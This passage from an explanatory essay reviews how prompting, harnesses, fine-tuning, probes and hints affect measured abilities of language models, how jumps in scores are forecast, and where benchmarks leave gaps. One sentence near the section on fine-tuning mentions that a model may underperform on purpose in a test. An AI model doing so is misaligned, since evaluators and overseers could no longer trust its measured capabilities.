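Berti and colleagues doubt that this holds for later models, citing scores such as 96.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GSM8K and 87.7 percent for OpenAI's o3 on a set of doctoral-level science questions. High scores alone don't settle the matter, because a tester also has to know what was in the prompt. Kojima and colleagues tested this more directly. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt and no examples, PaLM, which Google had not fine-tuned to follow instructions, rose from 25.5 to 66.1 percent on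 MultiArith. Examples were therefore not essential for this kind of reasoning even in 2022, provided the model could write out its steps.

A broader version of the claim has held up better. In the ARC-AGI-3 games described below, recent models receive neither solved examples nor instructions, yet they work out the rules in context from the results of their own moves. Attributing an ability to in-context learning also doesn't explain away the jump. If small and large models see the same examples and only the large ones benefit, the ability to learn from those examples itself appeared with scale.

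### Room to reason step by step

In Kojima and colleagues' results, written reasoning raised scores most on problems that take several steps. To join the last letters of four names, a model has to find each letter and then put them in order. It scored 0.2 percent when it had to answer at once and 57.6 percent when it could write the letters down. The added sentence made little difference on two tests of mostly single-step arithmetic, and the score on common-sense questions fell slightly. On one of those questions, the model reasoned sensibly that several options would help a person get in shape, but it named three when only one could count.

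A gain of this kind shows that the model could already do the separate steps and combine them when given space to write. The original zero still correctly shows that the model could not produce the answer in one go. Researchers should state which of these two abilities they mean.

Written reasoning works much less well as a check on small models. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues list other methods with similar thresholds. Asking a model whether its own proposed answer is true became the better way to measure how well it knows what it knows only at 52 billion parameters. Solving a problem as a series of simpler ones began to help at 175 billion, and reading explanations of the solved examples began to help at 280 billion.

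Using prompting methods such as step-by-step reasoning on every model in a family can make a jump in scores larger, because the methods may help only the larger models. Kojima and colleagues found this on MultiArith and GSM8K, where scores mostly stayed flat as model size increased when models answered directly, but rose steeply when they reasoned step by step. Writing a coherent chain of reasoning is itself difficult, so it is fairer to test small models by comparing the probabilities of possible answers, or by using multiple-choice questions and allowing for chance.

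The hardest part of BIG-Bench shows how quickly conclusions based on direct answers can go out of date. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) built BIG-Bench Hard from 23 tasks on which the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater (*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, 2023). GPT-3, PaLM and other leading models stayed below that level when asked for the answer directly. The set also came with prompts that demonstrate step-by-step reasoning. By the time of *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 did about as well as people or better on 17 of the 23 tasks.

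GPT-4 was also a different model, so this rise doesn't measure the effect of written reasoning. Some of the success may not have required much reasoning either. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) introduced replacement tasks with a much lower chance level and as few shortcuts as possible, which suggests that lucky guesses and shortcuts had inflated scores on the original set.

### Tools and surrounding software

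The harness, the software around the model, can also hide an ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the organization that runs the benchmark, gives two sets of scores for the same model on the same day, September 3, 2026. These are some of them:

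| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the harness changes the score by 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting. The higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

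OpenAI had described the likely cause five weeks earlier, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized long histories. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

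These settings, which are similar to those in the Provider Adapter, give the model only its own earlier reasoning, with no information about the games or how to solve them. The gain is therefore good evidence of an ability that the Standard harness had hidden. The row for no reasoning fits this explanation. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning off than at low effort, perhaps because it put more of its plan into the visible notes that the harness keeps, though nobody seems to have tested this.

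ARC Prize considers the lower score valid. It argues that the Standard harness tests all companies' models under the same conditions, to see whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores.

Comparisons between models go wrong when the harness changes along with the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, while Sol's came from the Standard harness, under which Astra scores 62.7 percent. The difference between the two models is still very large, but part of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

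Other software contributes part of the skill itself. *Chain of Code* (2023) describes a method in which a model writes a program and a computer runs it, and reports that code alone accounted for most of the method's performance on GSM8K. A good score then shows mainly that the model can turn a word problem into a program. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run its own code. In one maze game with guards, Astra built a path-finder, added combat rules and then added a model of the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no comparable help.

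### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so a model that passes a test afterwards may have learned the skill from the new training data. This is less likely when the amount of new data is small. Suppose a model scores zero on the million possible addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 999, and after fine-tuning on 50 solved problems it gets 90 percent of the others right. Fifty problems are very few to learn addition from, so the model probably had most of the skill already and mainly learned how to respond to the question. After fine-tuning on 500,000 solved problems, the same score would be weak evidence about the original model, since a network trained from scratch might learn addition from that much data.

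A failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence of inability than a failure after prompting, but it isn't proof. Kojima and colleagues cite a score of 33 percent on GSM8K for a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Their own method got 40.7 percent from a later version of GPT-3 by adding one sentence to the prompt. The two versions differ in training, so this is not a clean comparison. Still, it shows why a tester shouldn't treat the fine-tuned score as the most a model could ever do. (Fine-tuned scores also have a use in forecasting what a larger model will do without fine-tuning.)

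### Probing the model's internal states

A tester can also look for the information in the model's internal activations instead of its answers. The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the tester trains to predict the correct answer while keeping the model's parameters fixed. Because the probe is so simple, it has little capacity to solve the task by itself.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used this method to find out whether small models learn who did what to whom just from predicting text. They trained four models from scratch on Wikipedia articles. The test gave each model a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", and the model had to mark the words that answer it. The score, called F1, measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones. These are the results for the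 smallest and largest models, by parameter count without the word embeddings:

| Condition | 0.4 million parameters | 57 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network with a trained probe | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| Trained network, frozen, with a trained probe | 36.4 | 44.7 |
| Trained network, fully fine-tuned | 44.6 | 65.8 |

The first row is the important control. A network with random parameters already gets about 25 points, because the parts that the researchers train can pick up some of the task. For the larger model, learning to predict text therefore accounts for 18.6 points of the frozen score of 44.7. Griffiths and Musolesi express this as a share of the total gain over the untrained network:

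$$E = \frac{F_{\text{frozen}} - F_{\text{untrained}}}{F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{untrained}}}$$

This share fell from 0.60 for the smallest model to 0.47 for the largest, because the full fine-tuning score improved faster with size than the frozen score did. The largest model still had more of the information.

In the frozen condition, the researchers still trained the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the model's input, because the models had never seen the symbol that separates the question from the sentence. This could have helped the models adapt to the task, so the researchers also ran separate probes on models that had not been trained on the questions at all. These probes still reached F1 scores of 10 to 26. They had only 500 training examples, so their scores are not comparable with the ones above.

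A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that a simple function can read, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test that by switching off parts of the network. Griffiths and Musolesi switched off neurons that respond mainly to the person or thing doing the action. In small models, performance depended on these neurons, but in large models they hurt performance. Neurons that respond to the time of an action mattered at every model size. A tester who finds information with a probe should therefore describe it as present in the model, and claim an ability only if the model can be made to act on it.

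### Whether the help reveals an ability or supplies it

The same doubt applies to every form of help, from a phrase in the prompt to a week of fine-tuning. The most useful control is to give the same help to something that surely lacks the ability. If it also succeeds, the success comes from the help. For fine-tuning, the control could be a copy of the network that starts untrained and then has all its weights trained on the same data. Griffiths and Musolesi's untrained network is the right comparison for their frozen model, but interpreting the extra 21 points from full fine-tuning would require this fully trained copy. For a harness, the control could be a much weaker model or a program that makes random moves.

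The choice of test items can help too. A tester could fine-tune a model only on sums without carrying, then test it on sums that require a carry. Success would have to come from something the model learned before fine-tuning, since the fine-tuning data never demonstrated carrying. If the model succeeds only on problems like those in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuning probably supplied the skill. This control works less well when developers keep their original training data secret, because outsiders can't tell what the model had already learned.

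Plotting the score against the number of examples the model is given helps distinguish learning the format from learning the skill. A score that rises steeply after a few dozen examples and then levels off suggests that the model only needed to learn the format. Slow improvement over many thousands of examples looks more like learning the skill. There is no sharp boundary between the two, because a model that knows half of what a task requires can learn the rest from a moderate amount of data.

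A company worried about misuse has to consider anything a customer could get from the model with a cheap round of fine-tuning, so it matters little to the company whether the fine-tuning taught a skill or brought out one the model already had. The difference matters a great deal for a claim that an ability emerged at a certain scale. If 100 examples are enough to bring out addition in a model that had scored zero, and an untrained copy learns nothing from them, the model should not be counted as lacking the ability. The tester should then fine-tune progressively smaller models on the same 100 examples until one still cannot add.

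When a score stays at zero after all of these checks, the report should list what the tester tried, including the prompts, the number of attempts, the harness and the amount of fine-tuning data. "No correct answers on 2,000 problems, with or without written steps, and none after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples" is much stronger evidence that the ability is absent than a zero from one prompt, and the next tester can see what is still worth trying. A model may also underperform on purpose, and better prompts and tools might not raise its score then.

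## Predicting a jump before the larger model exists

Developers often want to know whether the next, larger model will pass a test that every current model fails. If current models already score above chance, developers can use those scores to make a forecast. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of its compute. If every current model scores at chance, the scores show no trend, so researchers have to extrapolate something else, such as the loss, the effect of fine-tuning or hints, or scores on other benchmarks.

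### Why a flat curve cannot be extended

Forecasters usually assume that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(a + b\log_{10} C), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, and the forecaster chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the small models. Two models are enough to determine both constants, but if both score near zero, a few lucky answers can determine the slope.

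Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP gets one of them right. The forecast for a model with 10²³ FLOP then depends on how a model with 10²¹ FLOP does:

| Correct answers at 10²¹ FLOP | Forecast accuracy at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent |
| 3 | 2.6 percent |
| 6 | 18 percent |

On a 1,000-question benchmark, a model with a true accuracy of 0.3 percent gets three answers right on average. It gets one or none right about a fifth of the time, and six or more about 8 percent of the time. The same model could therefore lead to different forecasts of a larger model's accuracy, depending on chance.

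van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show how badly this can go with real models. They fitted a sigmoid to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The curve predicted nearly 100 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12 percent.

### Why a good forecast of the loss is not enough

Loss is an obvious substitute for benchmark scores, since it falls smoothly even while scores stay flat. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that very small models can reveal the scaling law for loss. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. The smallest models train in under an hour on a single GPU.

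The method works only if the developer thoroughly tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 random configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, one was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

Small models need more tuning because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 73 percent chance of including a good configuration for the larger model, but a 28 percent chance for the smaller one. If a developer gives every size the same small amount of tuning, the small models will perform worse than they could, which could exaggerate a jump.

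Even a perfect forecast of the loss doesn't show which abilities a larger model will have. Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss. This helps a developer choose between two designs, because the one with the lower loss should be more capable overall. To predict performance on a particular task, the developer also needs to know how performance on that task depends on the loss. Lourie and colleagues also cite a finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably, and they warn that small errors compound when a forecaster extends the loss curve.

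Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation from loss to accuracy step by step. The loss on the correct option gives the probability of that option among everything the model could write. The tester divides this by the total probability of all the listed options, then checks whether the correct option has the largest share.

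The following made-up example has one question with four options, of which A is correct:

| Model | Probability of A | Probabilities of B, C and D | A's share of the four | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.25, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1 |

The probability of the correct answer, A, doubles at each step, but accuracy falls and then recovers because the medium model assigns a higher probability to option B than to A. The Brier score, where lower is better, also gets worse before it improves because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Even a perfect forecast of the probability of A would therefore not be enough to predict whether the medium model answers correctly.

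Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share fell to 40 percent when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options. Using the Brier score changed little, and using accuracy lowered the correlations further.

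They argue that averaging over many questions won't remove the problem, because gains and losses on the wrong options don't cancel out. This is less certain than the result for single questions, because they measured correlations, not the error of a forecast for a whole benchmark. They also mention other research that found clearer trends after averaging over dozens of benchmarks.

A forecaster could try to predict the probability of each wrong option as well. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute increases, which offers some hope for this approach. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

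### Fine-tuning small models and working backward

Snell and colleagues found that scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, stayed flat for weaker models even when measured by log-probability. They therefore kept the usual accuracy score and fine-tuned the models on each task. Fine-tuning lets weaker models score above chance, and more fine-tuning data lets even weaker models do so. If this threshold shifts in a regular pattern as the data increases, a forecaster can extrapolate backward to predict where the jump would occur without fine-tuning.

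They describe each curve by a flat stretch followed by a straight rise:

$$\text{score} = A\max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on its original training text, $B$ is the score on the flat stretch, $E$ is the loss at which the rise begins, and $A$ is the steepness of the rise. With $E = 1.9$, $B = 25$ percent and $A = 100$ points per unit of loss, a model with a loss of 2.0 scores 25 percent and one with a loss of 1.7 scores 45 percent.

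They then let $E$ depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

$$E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + c$$

If $k = 0.05$, $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 1.7$, the rise begins at a loss of 2.05 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and at 1.93 after 100. To forecast performance without fine-tuning, they set $D$ to the number of solved examples in the few-shot prompt. With five examples, the formula gives a loss of 1.78, so a model should start to do the task from a prompt only once its loss is that low.

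Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They took versions of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training and fine-tuned each on subsets of the task data, some with only a few hundred examples. They fitted all the constants together and used the larger models only to check the forecasts. The tasks were MMLU, CommonsenseQA, the school math problems of GSM8K, and CoLA, in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

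| Test | Error in the predicted loss | How far ahead the method worked, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3-fold |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9-fold |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3-fold |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9-fold |

The errors come from fits to all the saved 3-billion-parameter versions. To find how far ahead the method worked, the researchers removed the most advanced versions until the forecasts failed. They counted a forecast as successful if its error in loss was at most 0.1, which is fairly generous. In a separate example with Meta's LLaMA 2, they equated a loss difference of 0.15 with an increase from 70 to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 could put the threshold at nearly three times the correct model size.

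The fits were also sensitive to which data they included. Leaving out the most advanced saved version raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985, and leaving out one more lowered it to 0.102. On CoLA, leaving out the two smallest fine-tuning sets raised the error from 0.064 to 0.634. A forecaster who doesn't yet have the larger model can't tell which of these fits to trust, though large disagreement between them would be a useful warning.

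In the LLaMA 2 example, Snell and colleagues forecast performance on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models solved 0.04 percent of them, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16 percent. The researchers used the effects of fine-tuning to predict that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because no larger LLaMA 2 model was available.

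A developer can use the same method to compare training data. OpenLLaMA has a second version that differs only in its training text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, the researchers correctly predicted that the second version would rise above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. They measured both losses on the same outside text.

It is unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Neither adding a few examples to the prompt nor training a short string of artificial input tokens, with the model unchanged, moved it much, but even a very restricted update to the parameters moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. Snell and colleagues could not tell whether the update speeds up a change that more training would eventually cause or brings out an ability the model already has. Griffiths and Musolesi's experiments on who did what to whom suggest that fine-tuning can do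 more than bring out existing information, because full fine-tuning substantially changed the deeper layers of their models.

### Giving small models hints

van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier instead of training the models on it. They give each model part of a correct solution and measure how accuracy changes with the size of the hint. Suppose a model with 10²⁰ FLOP needs 60 percent of the solution to reach 20 percent accuracy, and a model with 10²¹ FLOP needs 40 percent. If every tenfold increase in compute replaces another 20 percentage points of the hint, a model with 10²³ FLOP should reach the same accuracy with no hint at all.

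The basic formula adds the hint level $H$ to the sigmoid:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1\log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

The researchers also allow for a minimum and a maximum score. They fit the constants to small models at many hint levels, then set $H$ to zero and $C$ to the compute of the larger model. Even models that fail the original test help fit the constants, because they succeed on some of the easier versions.

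They tried three kinds of hint. The first reveals the beginning of a written solution, and the second reveals the whole solution with some words hidden. The third uses a stronger model as a teacher, adding its scores for each possible next token to those of the tested model, and $H$ sets the teacher's weight.

The clearest results come from Delphi, an open set of models built for scaling research. The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted that score to within 3 percentage points, using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP and a teacher that could see the solutions. The prediction from an ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² FLOP.

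The hint method's thousandfold reach far exceeds the fine-tuning method's fourfold reach, but the two numbers measure different things. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to predict the loss at which scores begin to rise, while the hint method predicted the score of one particular model. The small Delphi models also came from a set designed for this kind of forecast, with several training runs at each size. With only one run per size, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, so differences between seeds can distort forecasts as well as scaling curves.

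Hints also worked for four families of models that had received further training after next-token prediction. Across these families and Delphi, the median forecast error on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions) was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary sigmoids. These forecasts averaged the results from partial solutions and partly hidden solutions. On Delphi, when the larger model had more than ten times the compute, one of these results was far too high and the other far too low. The average may be less reliable on a task where both errors go in the same direction.

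The main comparisons leave out benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero. That makes sense if the aim is to show a rise, but a safety team would also want to know how often the method predicts a jump that doesn't happen. The method also requires a correct, readable solution to each problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve, because models can already solve many of the problems that people can write good solutions for.

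### Using the scores of other model families

A forecaster can also look for a pattern across existing models. Training compute alone is a poor predictor of performance, because model families differ in how well they use it. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, used 4.6 times the training compute of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but scored 30.9 percent on MMLU, compared with 43.8 percent for Llama 2. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) based their predictions on a few measures of general ability instead of compute.

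They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on common benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills. They then used principal component analysis, which finds weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. Adding a second, which emphasized mathematics and code, and a third, which mainly reflected programming, brought the total to about 97 percent.

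To predict a new task, they fitted a sigmoid to these three factors:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)$$

$S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are a model's values on the factors, and the $\beta$ weights show how much each factor matters for the task. The researchers usually fitted the weights on 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then used them to predict the scores of 30 models trained with more.

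They tested this on four tasks from the 2022 catalogue of jumps: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value because too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. Forecasts based on the three factors were much more accurate than those based on training compute. With many models to fill in the curve, the apparent jumps looked like smooth but steep sigmoids.

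Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and later checked them on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The formulas predicted performance well on the four tasks. This is stronger evidence than a test on models that already existed, because the researchers could not adjust the formulas to fit the results.

But the formulas predict one of a model's scores from its other scores, so a developer can use them directly only once the model exists. To forecast an untrained model, the developer would first have to predict its three factors from its training compute. This is possible because the factors rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of compute within a family, but any errors in the predicted factors would add to the formula's own errors. Some of the weaker models must also score at least slightly above chance on the new task, because otherwise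 their scores form a flat curve with no trend to extrapolate.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. The forecast was less accurate for transcribing text from the phonetic alphabet, perhaps because none of the original benchmarks covered that skill. An ability that is only weakly related to the usual benchmarks could be even harder to predict from them.

### Why every forecast needs a test first

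The methods need different materials, but none can begin without a test of the ability:

| What the forecaster extrapolates | What the forecaster needs first |
|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | Questions with known answers |
| Effect of fine-tuning | A test and solved examples for training |
| Effect of hints | A test and a worked solution to each problem, or a good teacher model |
| Scores on other benchmarks | A test, some models that score above chance on it, and benchmarks of related skills |

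Forecasting the overall loss requires no task, but it predicts only how well a model will predict text. To forecast three-digit addition with one of the other methods before GPT-3, a researcher would first have had to think of testing addition and write some sums. A more precise forecast could not have revealed an ability that was missing from the list of tests.

The published successes also came on tasks where a jump was already known. Snell and colleagues checked their method on four tasks where larger OpenLLaMA models had already risen above chance, and Ruan and colleagues chose tasks from a catalogue of known jumps. Their results are good evidence that researchers can sometimes predict when a jump will come on such tasks. There is much less evidence that researchers can tell which of many untested tasks larger models will improve on.

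## Finding out what the chosen tests leave out

Every ability in the 2022 catalogue is there because someone had already written a test for it, so the catalogue gives little information about the task space, which is all the tasks one could test. When Wei and colleagues compiled it, they acknowledged that "we likely do not know the full scope" of the tasks that models can do from a prompt, because developers don't explicitly train models on those tasks.

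### How the choice of tasks changes the share of jumps

Suppose the task space contains 1,000 tasks. Today's models score above chance on 600 of them. Scores on another 50 will jump when larger models arrive, and scores on the last 350 will stay flat. The tasks with jumps are then 5 percent of the total.

A tester looking for jumps has good reason to skip the 600 tasks that models can already do. Of the other 400 tasks, 50 (12.5 percent) will show a jump. Each score is correct, but those 50 are 5 percent of all 1,000 tasks, so using the 12.5 percent figure for the full set overestimates the share by a factor of 2.5.

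Wei and colleagues encourage this kind of search when they call tasks that models cannot yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". It is more efficient, since a hundred tests drawn at random from the 400 would reveal 12 or 13 jumps, while a hundred drawn from all 1,000 would reveal about 5. But it would still miss more than 35 of the 50 jumps.

The same caution applies to BIG-Bench, whose tasks came from hundreds of contributors. Wei and colleagues classed 67 of its 210 tasks, or 32 percent, as emergent. To estimate the share among all possible tasks, researchers would need to know how the contributors' choices differed from a random sample, and nobody has a list of all tasks to sample from.

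The share of jumps also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. BIG-Bench's four arithmetic tests fell into four different groups. Counting arithmetic as one task, as four, or as one task per number of digits would change the share even if the models stayed the same. There is probably no definite number of emergent abilities, but testers can still look for kinds of tasks that have few or no tests.

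### Tasks that are easy to score

A benchmark needs answers that someone can score, preferably with a program, because human judges are slow and expensive. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) describes two popular benchmarks that a program can score. MMLU rewards recalling facts more than knowing when to decline a question. SWE-Bench, the larger collection that SWE-bench Verified comes from, covers only changes to Python projects that unit tests can check. Its score doesn't depend, for example, on whether other programmers could easily maintain the new code.

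These examples suggest, but don't prove, that ease of scoring decided what went into the benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) provides some further evidence. It analyzes a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. The leaderboard had scores on nine common benchmarks for 409 configurations, but only 103 had scores on all three of GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking, which imitate paid professional work or jobs that take many steps with tools. One reason may be that such tasks take longer than multiple-choice questions and so cost more to run. The operator may also have decided not to rerun older models on newer tests.

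In studying emergence, incomplete scores on existing benchmarks matter as much as missing benchmarks. A scaling curve requires scores from many models, including weak ones, and tests of long professional tasks often don't have them.

### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Builders of new benchmarks such as BIG-Bench Hard often look for tasks that current models can't do, because an easy test would soon be useless. In the invented example, such a builder draws only from the 400 tasks on which models score at chance, so jumps will look more common than they are.

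Builders create a stronger bias when they choose individual questions because a particular model gets them wrong. Suppose two models each answer half of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the builder keeps only the 500 questions that the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0 percent and the second about 50 percent, even though they scored the same on the full set. Real models share many of their mistakes, which makes the difference smaller.

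According to Wei and colleagues, the builders of TruthfulQA chose its questions adversarially against GPT-3, and no GPT-3 model of any size beat chance on it. The 280-billion-parameter Gopher scored more than 20 percent above chance. Gopher's advantage over GPT-3 could therefore come partly from the choice of questions.

The filter explains the rise within the Gopher family less well, because every Gopher model answered the same questions. It could still have contributed if the smaller Gopher models shared more of GPT-3's mistakes. The catalogue's threshold of 280 billion parameters for truthfulness therefore applies to questions selected to be hard for a similar model, and it might be lower on ordinary questions.

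### Reuse of the same datasets

Researchers also tend to reuse established tests. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) cites Koch and colleagues (2021) as evidence that benchmarks from a few elite institutions have become the main measures of progress in AI. It also cites Raji and colleagues (2021) on how this happened. Public contests on shared datasets had worked well for narrow problems such as speech recognition, and researchers then extended the approach to claims about general ability.

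Saxon and colleagues blame incentives for much of this. Academics want citations, and companies want to show that their latest product beats its rivals, so both have reason to use well-known tests. A carefully built test of a narrow skill takes more work than a heavily promoted one and, in the short term, has no more impact.

The number of published benchmarks can hide this reuse. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 22 were mixed collections or bundles of existing datasets. They also checked which multilingual datasets developers had reported scores on for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. For 93 percent of the model-dataset pairs, there was no reported score. The reported scores came from a handful of datasets, and developers almost never used datasets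 that native speakers had written from scratch.

Reuse also gives test questions more time to leak into training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for leaks by comparing how seven recent models did on original questions and on nine paraphrases of each. On PAWS-X, an established test of recognizing paraphrases, 67.9 percent of the combinations of model and language showed signs of a leak. On three newer tests of knowledge, the figure was between 0 and 1.7 percent. A jump in scores on an old dataset may need more checking than one on a new dataset. However, the method could miss leaks in languages with little text online, because good paraphrases are harder to generate in those languages.

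### Languages with very few tests

The 51 benchmarks contain 242 datasets in 219 languages, but coverage is uneven. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets, while many languages appear in only one. (Uppadhyay and colleagues put the share of single-dataset languages at 36 percent, but the count they give, 48 of 219, is 22 percent.) The Oceanic languages, a branch of the Austronesian family, do not appear at all.

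The range of tasks tested differs even more between languages. The ten languages with the most resources have tests in a median of 14 task categories, while the 160 languages with few resources typically have tests in only one to three. In the group with the fewest resources, translation accounts for 29 percent of the entries, and judging sentiment or classifying text accounts for another 25 percent. Coding, safety and following instructions account for about 1 percent each.

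Most languages therefore have no test that could reveal a jump in coding or in following instructions. The catalogue includes answering questions in Persian because somebody contributed a Persian test to BIG-Bench. If larger models suddenly became able to write programs from instructions in Khmer, there might be no dataset that would show it.

Translation fills some of these gaps, but a translated test keeps the choices made for the English one. Of all the combinations of dataset and language, 56 percent are translations from English, 36 percent are original and 8 percent are partly adapted. A translated test can show whether an ability already tested in English carries over to another language. It will miss abilities that matter mainly in that language, such as choosing the right form of address for an older relative. Original tests are better at finding these abilities, but they usually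 cover few languages.

The scoring rule may cause some of the flat curves in these languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that exact match and rules such as BLEU, which researchers developed largely for English, work poorly in languages where words take many forms or have no standard spelling. A model could give a correct answer with an unexpected word ending and score zero.

### Mapping a benchmark's gaps from inside a model

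To find gaps in a benchmark, a tester needs a list of what the benchmark could contain. Bohacek and colleagues derive their list from a language model's internal activations, using a network called a sparse autoencoder.

Bohacek and colleagues start with an autoencoder that other researchers have already trained on the model. It takes the activations at one layer and rebuilds them from a large dictionary of features. A penalty during training limits it to a few features at a time, so each feature tends to stand for something fairly specific. A language model then writes a short label for each feature, based on the texts that activate it most strongly. They call these labelled features concepts. The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has about 65,000 of them.

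They then run the benchmark's items through the model and record how strongly each concept activates. For concept $c$ and item $i$, with $T_i$ tokens, they average the activation $a_c$ over the tokens so that long items don't count for more:

$$s_{c,i} = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} a_c(t)$$

The coverage of the concept by benchmark $b$ is its total over all items, divided by the average total for the $K$ concepts in the dictionary:

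$$\text{coverage}_{b,c} = \frac{\sum_i s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_i s_{c',i}}$$

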